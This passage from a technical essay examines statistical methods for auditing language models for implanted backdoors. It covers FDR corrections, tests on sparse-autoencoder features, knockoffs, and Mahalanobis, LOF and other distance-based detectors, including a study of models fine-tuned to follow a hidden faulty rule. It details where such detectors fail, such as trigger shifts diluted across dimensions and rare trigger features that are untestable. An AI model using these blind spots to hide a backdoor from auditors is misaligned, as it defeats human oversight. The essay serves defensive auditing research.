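Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the FDR for screening, where too many false leads would burden a second round of tests. An auditor's search fits that description, but an FDR of 10% does not mean that 90% of the features reported in a particular model are real. In a clean model, every reported feature is false, so V/R is 1 whenever the procedure reports anything. To hold the FDR at 10%, the procedure must therefore report nothing in at least 90% of clean models. If one model in 1,000 has an implant,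 an auditor who screens 1,000 models at an FDR of 10% could report features in about 100 of the clean ones.

### Features too rare to test

Suppose an auditor compares suspect documents with an equal number of reference documents, and a feature fires in k documents altogether. If the feature has nothing to do with the grouping, each of those k documents is equally likely to be in either group. The strongest result possible is that all k are in the suspect group, and its probability is

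p = (1/2)ᵏ

as long as k is small compared with the size of the groups. No choice of statistic can improve on this. To pass Bonferroni at 5% among 10 million features, the feature needs (1/2)ᵏ ≤ 0.000000005, and the smallest k that achieves it is 28. With 27 firings, all of them in suspect documents, the p-value is 0.0000000075, which is too high. Under Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, with 20 true signals that all pass, 23 firings are enough. Under Benjamini–Yekutieli the number is 27.

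These counts are of documents, not tokens, because a feature that fires on 40 tokens of one document gives roughly one independent observation. If a feature fires in one suspect document in 10,000, the auditor needs about 280,000 suspect documents to expect it to fire in 28 of them, plus the same number of reference documents. Many features never fired in Templeton and colleagues' sample, so no test on that sample could have flagged them.

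*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes an experiment that ranked features by how selectively they responded to particular tokens. The top tokens of the twelve highest-ranked features occurred only 3 to 29 times in fresh text, too few to experiment on. With three occurrences, a balanced comparison can't yield a p-value below 1/8.

An auditor can use a slightly less strict threshold by leaving out features that could not have passed the test. If only a million of the 10 million features fire in 25 or more documents, the auditor can divide 5% by a million, and 25 firings are then enough. This is valid because the total number of firings does not depend on which documents are suspect. It is not valid to leave out features because they show no difference between the groups. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features received a nonzero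 score on a given example, because the others did not respond to the change in the input. Picking the best feature from that smaller set still counts as searching all 425,984.

A smaller suspect group helps more. If suspect documents make up 1% of the total, the best possible p-value is 0.01ᵏ, and five firings are enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. But an auditor can isolate such a group only if they already have a good idea of where the trigger is.

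A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens b times in B shuffles, many programs report a p-value of b/B, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend (b + 1)/(B + 1) instead. In their example, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero even when no gene differs between the groups, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. With 10 million features and the same number of shuffles for each, there would be almost 10,000 such false positives.

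With B shuffles, the correct formula never gives a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so a feature needs about 200 million shuffles to pass a Bonferroni correction for 10 million features at the 0.05 level. When the sample is small, more shuffling may not help, because there may be too few different ways to shuffle. Six suspect models and six clean ones can be divided into two groups of six in only 924 ways, so no feature compared across those models can have a one-sided p-value below about 0.001. Some analysts pool the shuffled scores of all features to get finer-grained p-values. This assumes that every feature has the same null distribution, which is false when one feature fires in five documents and another in five thousand.

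### When the textbook null is too narrow

All the thresholds so far are based on the assumption that harmless scores have a standard deviation of exactly 1. A small error in that figure can greatly change the number of harmless features with extreme scores. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the expected number of harmless features above 5.73, out of 10 million, rises from 0.05 to nearly 1. If it is 1.5, the number is about 670.

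*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) showed that errors of this size occur in real data. Its main examples come from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. One study compared the activity of 3,226 genes between seven breast cancer patients with a BRCA1 mutation and eight with a BRCA2 mutation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, using the textbook null, reported 107 genes. But even near zero, where most genes should be unaffected, the scores spread much more widely than the textbook null predicts.

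Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the data. The analyst assumes that most scores near zero come from null cases, fits a normal curve to the central peak, and uses its mean and standard deviation in place of 0 and 1. With this "empirical null", the number of discoveries in the BRCA study fell from 107 to 0. The correction can also add discoveries. In an HIV study of 7,680 genes, where the central peak had a standard deviation of only about 0.75, the number rose from 22 to 180.

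He combined this with a measure for individual cases, the local false discovery rate. If a share p₀ of all cases are null, f₀(z) is the density of null scores and f(z) the density of all scores, then

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a case with score z is null. In a prostate cancer study, 17 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, and the null distribution predicted 2.68, so the local rate was 2.68/17, or about 16%. The ordinary false discovery rate (FDR) averages over every case beyond a threshold, so it understates the chance that a case just past the threshold is null. The local rate can also incorporate prior knowledge. In Efron's example, a gene's local rate drops from 40% to 6.9% if its prior probability of being null was 50% rather than the 90% assumed for genes in general.

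Efron listed several reasons why a textbook null fails, and most have a counterpart in a search through features. The groups may differ in some way nobody recorded. His patients may have differed in age or general health, and an auditor's suspect prompts may be longer than the reference prompts. The samples may also not be independent. The BRCA measurements showed correlated batches, and prompts written from one template would be correlated too. Shuffling the labels does not reveal either problem. When Efron shuffled the BRCA data, the resulting null was almost exactly the textbook one.

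When tests are correlated, the share of false discoveries can be far above or below its average, even if each null score is normally distributed. Efron ran 1,000 simulations of 3,000 scores each, including 2,700 true nulls that were as strongly correlated as the BRCA genes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to 10%, averaged 9.1% false discoveries across all runs, but the average was 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest spread of scores and 29% in the 5% with the widest. An auditor who examines one dictionary on one set of prompts has only a single run. Features that respond to related text rise and fall together, so the share of false discoveries in that run may be far from the average.

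Scores for sparse features have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Suppose a harmless feature fires in 1 document in 1,000, and the suspect group has 1,000 documents. The expected count is 1 and its standard deviation is also about 1, so a count of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean. The actual probability of a count of 5 or more is 0.37%, about 116 times what the normal distribution gives. Ten million such features would produce about 36,600 counts this high, compared with the 317 expected under a normal distribution.

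An empirical null does not fix this, because a normal curve fitted to the centre of the scores does not describe a tail of a different shape. For rare features, exact calculations such as (1/2)ᵏ are safer. Estimating the null also makes the estimated local false discovery rate two or three times less precise near the point where Efron would report a discovery.

The empirical null suits comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning probably shifts almost every feature a little, so the hypothesis that a feature has not changed at all is nearly always false and of no interest. Efron faced a similar problem with 3,748 California high schools, each scored on the gap in mathematics results between advantaged and disadvantaged students. The textbook null gave eight times as many significant schools as the empirical one, a result he called "completely untrustworthy". With an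 empirical null, the auditor asks which features changed much more than is usual for this model. But Efron assumed that at least 90% of cases are null, and an implant that moderately altered a large part of the dictionary would widen the central peak and count as normal.

### Knockoffs

Another option is to construct a null for each feature. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced a general method for this, called model-X knockoffs. The analyst gives every feature Xⱼ an artificial copy X̃ⱼ, generated without looking at the labels. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.

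A feature is null, in this method, if it provides no information about the label once all the other features are known. An analysis has no means of telling a null feature from its copy, so the difference between their measured importance, Wⱼ, is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many null features have W above t. To hold the FDR at q, the analyst reports all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

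(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) explain in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the knockoff copies act as negative controls. The method needs no assumption about how the features relate to the label, but the analyst must know the distribution of the features exactly.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The inputs were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Estimating how features vary together requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and dropped the other 98.4%.

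The copies came from a formula that is exact for normally distributed features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and S is a diagonal matrix with the same number s in every position, then

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

For a single feature with variance 1 and s = 0.95, the copy is 0.05X plus noise with variance 0.9975. The copy has the same variance as the original, but their correlation is only 0.05. Enkhbayar capped s at 0.95 and used a lower value when the features were too strongly correlated to allow 0.95.

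A logistic regression then predicted the sentiment of each sentence from the 512 features and their copies (1,024 columns in total), with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. W was the size of a feature's coefficient minus the size of its copy's. At a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. By the formula above, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

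The best evidence that the procedure found something is that 332 of the 512 features had a positive W. If all of them were null, no more than about half should have had one, or 256 give or take 11. A language model could plausibly represent sentiment, so the surplus is not surprising. But it could also arise if the copies were poor imitations, and there is reason to think they were.

Sparse features are zero on most inputs and never negative, whereas a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The third-ranked feature in the experiment was active on only 5.2% of inputs, so it is easy to distinguish from its copy. Enkhbayar acknowledges the "Gaussian surrogate" in the abstract, but the paper also lists a guarantee that requires no assumption of normality. Barber and colleagues proved that the FDR can exceed its target by an amount that depends on the error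 in the estimated distribution, and they cite cases with heavy-tailed data in which matching the means and covariances was not enough.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, proved that normal copies control the FDR in large samples if the importance measure depends only on means and covariances. On genetic data about HIV drug resistance, which are categorical and far from normally distributed, the measured rate stayed near the target in almost all cases. However, Enkhbayar's measure uses the coefficients of a penalised logistic regression, which depend on more than means and covariances, so the proof does not cover it. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes a check that would help show whether the procedure still controls the FDR, but Enkhbayar does not report one. In this check, the analyst keeps the real features, invents labels that depend on a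 known subset of them, runs the procedure many times, and counts the false discoveries.

The figures offered as signs of quality are weak evidence. The 129 selected features have an average W of 0.363, and the others have an average size of 0.067, a ratio of 5.4. Enkhbayar also reports a standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) of 1.79 and calls it large. But Enkhbayar formed the groups by sorting on W, so they must differ in W. Drawing 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and putting the top 129 in one group would give a ratio of about 2 and a standardised difference of about 2.7, which is higher than the reported 1.79. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% isn't independent confirmation either, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences.

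The experiment also does not show that the other 383 features are noise. In his prostate study, Efron estimated that about 420 genes were affected, but only 51 had a local false discovery rate low enough to report. A knockoff analysis can also miss real features because two features that carry the same information are each null once the other is known. A null feature has a negative W half the time, so a strongly negative W does not establish Enkhbayar's interpretation that the feature is "actively misleading". The statement that "at most 10%" of the 129 are false is also too strong, because an FDR is an average over repetitions and this was one run with one random seed.

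The filter is the largest obstacle for an auditor looking for a backdoor, because it can remove features that rarely fire. One of the features that passed was active on 6.5% of inputs. A feature active on 0.1% would need to be 65 times as strong when it fired to have the same average activation. A feature for a secret phrase that appears in none of the 4,096 sentences would have an average of zero. Enkhbayar lists the loss of rare features as a limitation and suggests testing groups of features first.

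### Comparisons that nobody counts

A correction is reliable only if the analyst's value of m reflects the whole search, and most searches involve many more comparisons than the final one. An auditor may try several layers, retrain the dictionary with different random seeds, change the threshold for calling a feature active, and switch between measures of difference. With 26 layers of 16,384 features, five seeds, four thresholds and three measures, there are about 25.6 million comparisons. If they were independent, the highest score from a harmless feature would be about 5.5, compared with 4.0 for a single layer analysed once. Repeated analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but correcting for only 16,384 tests is still not enough.

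Published work contains many such choices, usually made in good faith. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) filters the features of a dictionary, tries shortlists of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 features, picks the best-performing classifier and ranks features by its coefficients. It also favours features that rank high across the different fits, which gives some protection against a single lucky fit. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about a model that predicts the structure of molecules, discloses that the range of firing frequencies in its main comparison "was not our first design". An earlier comparison in a different range had found no difference. The experimenters say they changed the range because almost no feature in the earlier one was clearly interpretable, which is a sensible reason. Without the disclosure, readers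 could not have known to count the earlier comparison as an attempt.

The usual remedy is to select features on one part of the data and test them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the dictionaries, 20% to score the features and 20% for the final test. Between 605 and 1,453 features per dictionary cleared the scoring threshold, and 150 went on to the final test. The experimenters chose those 150 because they cleared the threshold, so they do not present that as a finding. Kumar, by contrast, selected and tested his feature on the same samples.

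If an auditor selects features on one dataset and confirms them on another, they can try any number of layers and thresholds on the first, shortlist 20 features, and correct only for those 20. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.0025 on the confirmation data, which is about 2.8 standard deviations, or nine firings all on the same side instead of 28. The two datasets must be independent, so prompts from the same template can't be split between them, and the auditor can use the confirmation data only once.

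However, splitting a fixed set of documents does not make rare features easier to find. Suppose a feature fires in 28 suspect documents and no reference documents, with the 28 split evenly between the two parts. If all 10 million features fired 14 times in the selection part, about 610 harmless ones would also fire only in suspect documents by chance. The auditor would need a shortlist of about 630 to include them all, and with 630 tests a feature needs 14 one-sided firings to be confirmed, so the total is still 28, the same as without splitting. Collecting new data does help, because an auditor who knows what the shortlisted features respond to can gather more text of that kind for both groups.

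### Real differences with innocent causes

After these corrections, the auditor can conclude that a feature's activity is associated with the grouping and chance is an unlikely explanation. But with enough data, even a trivial association will pass. If a feature's average strength differs between two groups of documents by one hundredth of a standard deviation, it has an even chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for 10 million features when each group contains about 657,000 documents.

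A feature can also pass a statistical test but have little effect on the model's behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features on 7,063 prompts, then measured the effects of changing those features on 1,755 other prompts. They point out that controlling selection errors doesn't test those effects. In one example, which they chose afterwards as an illustration, a model had to name the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed its answer, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

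A p-value can't distinguish a harmful cause from a harmless one, because the null hypothesis is only that there is no association. If a company fine-tunes a model on medical records, the model's features for drug names will differ from those of the original model, and they can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction as easily as a feature for a secret trigger phrase can.

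## Distance from normal in high-dimensional activation space

An auditor can avoid testing millions of features by reducing each activation to one number, its distance from the activations the model produces on trusted inputs. This takes only one test per input, needs no dictionary, and can in principle detect a change in any direction. But a distance adds up contributions from thousands of coordinates, and their ordinary variation can hide a large change in one.

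### How distances concentrate

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a general result about what happens to distances as the number of dimensions grows. Let Dₘ be the distance between a random query point and a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any positive constant. The relative variance is

RVₘ = Var(Dₘᵖ) / (E[Dₘᵖ])²

If RVₘ approaches zero as m grows, then for a fixed number of data points and any ε > 0, however small, the probability that

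farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

approaches 1. The proof divides each Dₘᵖ by its average. The condition forces every one of these ratios towards 1, so the smallest and the largest of them also approach 1, and the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far away.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution meet the condition unless their distribution has extremely heavy tails. Some correlated coordinates also meet it. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, every coordinate was correlated with every other, yet a simulation gave almost the same result as independent coordinates. For a million independent, uniformly distributed points, the farthest was roughly 10 million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but about 4 times as far in 20 dimensions.

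The effect is easy to calculate for a standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The distance is therefore close to √4,096 = 64, with a standard deviation of about 90/(2 × 64), or 0.7. Nearly all points lie between 62 and 66 units from the mean.

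Distances between pairs of points behave the same way. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives that, for independent coordinates, the mean distance grows with the square root of the dimension while the spread stays bounded. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, two random points are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Out of a million reference points, the farthest from a given point would be only about 10% further away than the nearest. Using angles instead does not help, because the cosine of the angle between two random points is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64.

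### One large shift and many small ones

Suppose a trigger moves an activation by 10 standard deviations along one coordinate. An auditor who looked at that coordinate alone would notice at once. But the shift adds only 100 on average to the squared distance, because the coordinate's contribution changes from z² to (z + 10)². The total rises from about 4,096 to 4,196, an increase of 1.1 times the total's standard deviation, and the distance rises from 64.0 to 64.8. A threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of normal activations would catch only about 12% of the triggered ones.

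A harmless difference, such as longer prompts, might instead shift every coordinate by 0.15 standard deviations. No single coordinate would look unusual, but the squared distance would rise by 4,096 × 0.15² ≈ 92, almost as much as with the trigger. A standard Gaussian has the same spread in every direction, so these small shifts combine into a shift of 9.6 standard deviations along the diagonal. The distance measures only how far an activation has moved, and an auditor also needs the direction to tell a trigger from a long prompt.

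The table shows how the problem grows with the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of squared distance | AUROC for a shift of 10 in one coordinate | Shift in every coordinate that adds as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | above 0.999 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 14 | above 0.999 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 90 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 65,536 | 362 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

Testing directions one at a time avoids this dilution. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 10 million features, the threshold is 5.73 standard deviations, and a shift of 10 would almost always exceed it. But this works only if the dictionary has a feature that points in nearly the same direction as the shift. If the closest feature is at 60 degrees to the shift, its value rises by only 5 standard deviations, and the test misses the shift about three times in four.

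Real activations are also far from a standard Gaussian. In many language models, a few coordinates take values hundreds of times larger than typical, often at the first token of a text. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate contributes 10,000 to the squared distance on average, more than twice as much as all the others together. Its contribution has a standard deviation of about 14,000, so the 100 that the trigger adds is less than 1% of that. An auditor who ranks inputs by raw distance would mostly be ranking them by this one coordinate.

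### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for coordinates that vary by different amounts or vary together. If μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean of the trusted data, in units of the data's spread in that direction. For example, suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The coordinates usually rise and fall together, so a point where they have opposite signs is much more unusual.

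The rescaling stops a very large coordinate from dominating the distance, but ordinary variation in the other directions can still dilute an unusual value in one. Rescaled normal data follow a standard Gaussian, so a trigger that moves an activation by 10 standard deviations in one direction adds only 100 to a squared distance that averages 4,096.

The auditor also has to estimate Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates. A sample of 1,000 trusted activations varies in at most 999 directions. The estimated variance in the remaining 3,097 directions is zero, so the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and a new activation with any component in those directions would be infinitely far from normal.

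One remedy is to ignore the directions with no variance, as Johnston and colleagues did for one of their scores because they had few samples relative to the dimension. A trigger that moves activations in a direction the trusted data never used would then add nothing to the score, although that direction might be the best evidence available. Another remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. The constant determines how much a new direction raises the score, and the trusted data provide little basis for choosing it. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had to make a similar choice when rescaling image features. They picked the setting that worked best on a validation set containing some outliers, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

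Having more samples than dimensions solves the problem of the missing inverse but leaves a bias. The estimated Σ fits the activations used to compute it better than it fits new ones. If n trusted activations come from a normal distribution in d dimensions, their own squared Mahalanobis distances average about d, but a fresh activation from the same distribution averages about

d × n / (n − d)

When the covariance Σ is estimated from 8,192 trusted activations in 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of new trusted activations averages about 8,192, twice the average for those used in the estimate. With ten trusted activations per dimension, the average for new ones is about 4,551, which is five standard deviations above 4,096. An auditor who set the threshold on the activations used to estimate Σ would flag almost every new input, harmless or not. The auditor can avoid this by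 setting the threshold on trusted activations left out of the estimate.

### Local density and hubs

A single mean and covariance matrix describe trusted data poorly when the data form several clusters. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, introduced the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of points around p with the density around its neighbours. The k-distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

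reach(p, o) = the larger of o's k-distance and the distance from p to o

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over p's k nearest neighbours o)

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over the same neighbours

Using the k-distance as a minimum smooths out random differences among points that are very close together. A point deep inside a cluster has a LOF of about 1, and an isolated point has a higher one.

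Breunig and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the local outlier factor (LOF) with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense one and two isolated points. One isolated point is closer to the dense cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to one another, so a distance threshold cannot flag it without also flagging points in the loose cluster. If neighbours are about 1 apart in the dense cluster and 10 apart in the loose one, and the isolated point is 5 from its neighbours, its LOF is about 5, while points in the loose cluster have an LOF of about 1.

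Dilution also affects LOF. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, a shift of 10 along one coordinate increases the typical distance to trusted points from 90.5 to 91.1, so LOF rises by less than 1%. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proved that standard outlier scores based on distance or density all concentrate as the dimension grows, and proposed a score that does not concentrate. It measures how long every point's list of nearest neighbours must be, as a share of the data, for the point being scored to appear on a given fraction of the lists.

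He also showed that in high dimensions this score depends on the point's squared distance from the mean, expressed in standard deviations, and on how heavy-tailed the data are. The trigger raises that squared distance by only 1.1 standard deviations. A score's values can therefore be well spread out and still fail to detect the trigger.

High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. A point slightly closer to the mean than the rest can become the nearest neighbour of many points that are far from one another. Anti-hubs are points that appear on few or no lists of neighbours. Hubs and anti-hubs occur together because the total number of places on these lists is fixed. If 10,000 points each list 10 neighbours, there are 100,000 places, and if 100 hubs take 700 each, the other 9,900 points share 30,000, or about 3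 each. If those places were distributed at random, nearly 500 points would appear on no list. Without hubs, the expected number would be less than one. Some outlier detectors flag these unlisted points, and Angiulli reports that such methods have high false positive rates.

In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five open language models. They took 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and measured the Euclidean distances between the models' final activations for those passages. They counted a point as a hub if it was among the 10 nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Hubs appeared in all five models, often as neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Hubs also appeared among the models' vectors for vocabulary items, where the top ones were mostly "junk" tokens such as odd runs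 of spaces. In three of the five models, these vocabulary hubs appeared even though the distances between the vectors did not concentrate around a single value. An auditor who looks up the trusted example nearest to a flagged input may therefore find a hub that is unrelated to the input.

Some hubs are harmless. When Nielsen and colleagues ranked vocabulary items by the probability that language models gave them as the next token, the hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. These tokens are often the correct prediction, and the models were more accurate when their top prediction was a hub.

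### When distances remain informative

Beyer and colleagues warned that their theorem does not apply to all high-dimensional data. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them, that cluster is clearly closer than the others. Near and far points also remain distinguishable when the data have few underlying degrees of freedom. When they simulated points on a two-dimensional plane, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance stayed about the same however many coordinates they added.

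Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse of the theorem, that for a large enough sample, distances concentrate only if the relative variance goes to zero. They then examined data in which hidden factors influence many coordinates at once. In the simplest case, coordinate i equals aᵢy plus independent noise, where y is a shared factor with mean 0. The relative variance of the squared distance from the mean approaches

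Var(y²) / (E[y²] + total noise variance / Σ aᵢ²)²

If y is a standard normal variable and adds as much variance to each coordinate as the noise does, the limit is 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5, which is a thousand times the standard Gaussian's 0.0005. The distances then stay spread out no matter how many dimensions there are. But if y influences only one coordinate in 100, the limit is 2/(1 + 100)², or about 0.0002, and the distances are nearly equal.

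Language-model activations probably have many shared factors, such as topic and sentence position, which make ordinary distances better at separating topics but worse at revealing a small implant. In the example with equal contributions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 5,800 in 4,096 dimensions, so an extra 100 from a trigger is too small to detect. Mahalanobis distance recovers some of the signal by scaling down the shared factor.

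Concentration itself can be less harmful than it looks. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, treated each observed point as a true position plus random noise and asked how often the noise changes which of two points is closer to a third. Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, y has the same true position as x, and z is truly a distance D away. Their formula for the probability of still observing y as the closer one then reduces to

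Φ(D² / √(12d + 8D²))

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ is as in the AUROC formula. In 4,096 dimensions, D = 10 gives a probability of 0.67, not much better than a coin toss. With D = 30 it is 0.9999, although the two observed distances are about 90.5 and 95.4, a difference of only 5%. Distances can be nearly equal and still be in the right order.

Vandaele and colleagues showed that if the true gap in squared distance grows faster than the square root of the dimension, the observed order becomes almost certainly correct. If the gap grows more slowly, the order becomes random. This helps an auditor when an implant changes more coordinates in a wider model. A shift of fixed size along one direction does not grow with dimension, so the noise eventually hides it.

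### A test on two language models

Johnston and colleagues tested such scores on real activations. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B questions on arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment and logical inference. Sixteen "Alice-like" names meant the model should answer correctly, and sixteen "Bob-like" names meant it should apply a faulty rule. The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer, so wrong answers did not reliably reveal its use.

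The trusted data were the easiest quarter of questions, with one of the first four Alice-like names. The test data were the hardest quarter and used the last twelve Alice-like and last twelve Bob-like names. The detectors therefore had to generalise to new names and harder questions, and the AUROC measured how well they separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts within the test data.

The main scores were the Mahalanobis distance and LOF of the activations at each layer. A third score was the number of SAE features unseen in trusted data, using SAEs trained on the model before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Llama, with each score combined across layers.

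| Task | Llama learned the faulty rule | Mahalanobis | LOF | Unseen SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Squaring | Yes | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Population | Yes | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 |
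| Hemisphere | No | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.501 |
| Science questions | No | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.455 |
| Logical inference | No | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.496 |

Johnston and colleagues report mean AUROCs of 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.762 for LOF and 0.737 for the count of unseen features. These averages are misleading because detection was almost perfect in arithmetic and close to chance elsewhere, so no task had a score near them.

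The low scores on three tasks are not failures, because Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two kinds of name and there was no faulty rule to detect. These tasks serve as an accidental control, since the names still differed and the detectors mostly did not react to them. The detectors did fail on Population and Sentiment, where Llama's answers changed with the name.

The count of unseen features adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers, and concluded that most detectors that use activations draw the same distinctions. But AUROCs don't show how a detector scored individual prompts, so two detectors could both do well on a task and still miss different prompts. The correlation is also 0.99 across the ten tasks in the table, but only about 0.5 across the five that are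 not arithmetic. Five tasks are too few for a firm estimate, but the 0.99 may largely reflect both detectors doing better on arithmetic than on the other tasks.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were, dividing the squared distance between their mean activations by the total variance of all coordinates. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These limits fit the Gaussian example well. In 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations and a predicted AUROC of 0.63, and a ratio of 0.1 to a shift of about 20 and a predicted AUROC of 0.999. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the match may be partly luck.

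Detection improved when the detector could also use unlabelled test prompts. The best such method, "quantum entropy", rescales the activations so that trusted data have the same variance in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most. Its mean AUROC was higher than that of Mahalanobis distance by 0.12 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama.

The improvement depends on how common the anomalies are. If half the test inputs are shifted by 10 standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 26, which makes the direction easy to find. If only one input in 1,000 is shifted, the variance rises to 1.1. That is less than the apparent variance of about 1.45 that chance alone would produce in the most variable direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, given a sample of 100,000 inputs.

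Some detectors used estimates of how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the model's choice between "Yes" and "No". They did worse on average than detectors based on activations, but on logical inference with Mistral the best of them scored 0.957, while LOF on activations scored 0.513. So a faulty rule can change how a model reaches its answer without moving its activations unusually far.

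### Shifts in the reference data

In the original version of the question sets, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. A detector could therefore succeed by picking up the different name, without detecting any change in how the model answered. Johnston and colleagues introduced the additional names to prevent this. With Mistral and Mahalanobis distance, detection was then the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and in many cases much worse, so part of the earlier success had come from recognising a name.

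On modular addition with the new names, the fine-tuned Mistral model barely changed its answers from one group of names to the other, yet LOF had an AUROC of 0.999 and quantum entropy 1.000. The activations apparently differed between the two groups. This is a warning to auditors that an almost perfect detector may be picking up a difference that hardly affects the model's behaviour.

Kauffmann and colleagues documented a similar problem in image inspection, where they could check which pixels a detector relied on. One detector, which estimated the density of normal images, identified defective pieces of wood with an AUROC of 0.947. But the pixels behind its scores had a similarity of only about 0.32 to the marked defects, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the detector responded mainly to the wood grain, not to the small holes that were the defect. They traced this to the concentration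 of distances, because when all distances are nearly equal, this type of density estimate reduces to the distance from the average image, and the grain affects that distance more than a few small holes do.

The name experiment also had a shift unrelated to the faulty rule, between easy and hard questions. The research group EleutherAI, which ran the experiment, plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions at layer 16. The direction of greatest variation separated normal from anomalous prompts. The direction of second-greatest variation separated trusted prompts from normal test prompts, and may have followed city size, which determined a question's difficulty. Mahalanobis distance combines both differences, so a normal prompt about a small town can look anomalous.

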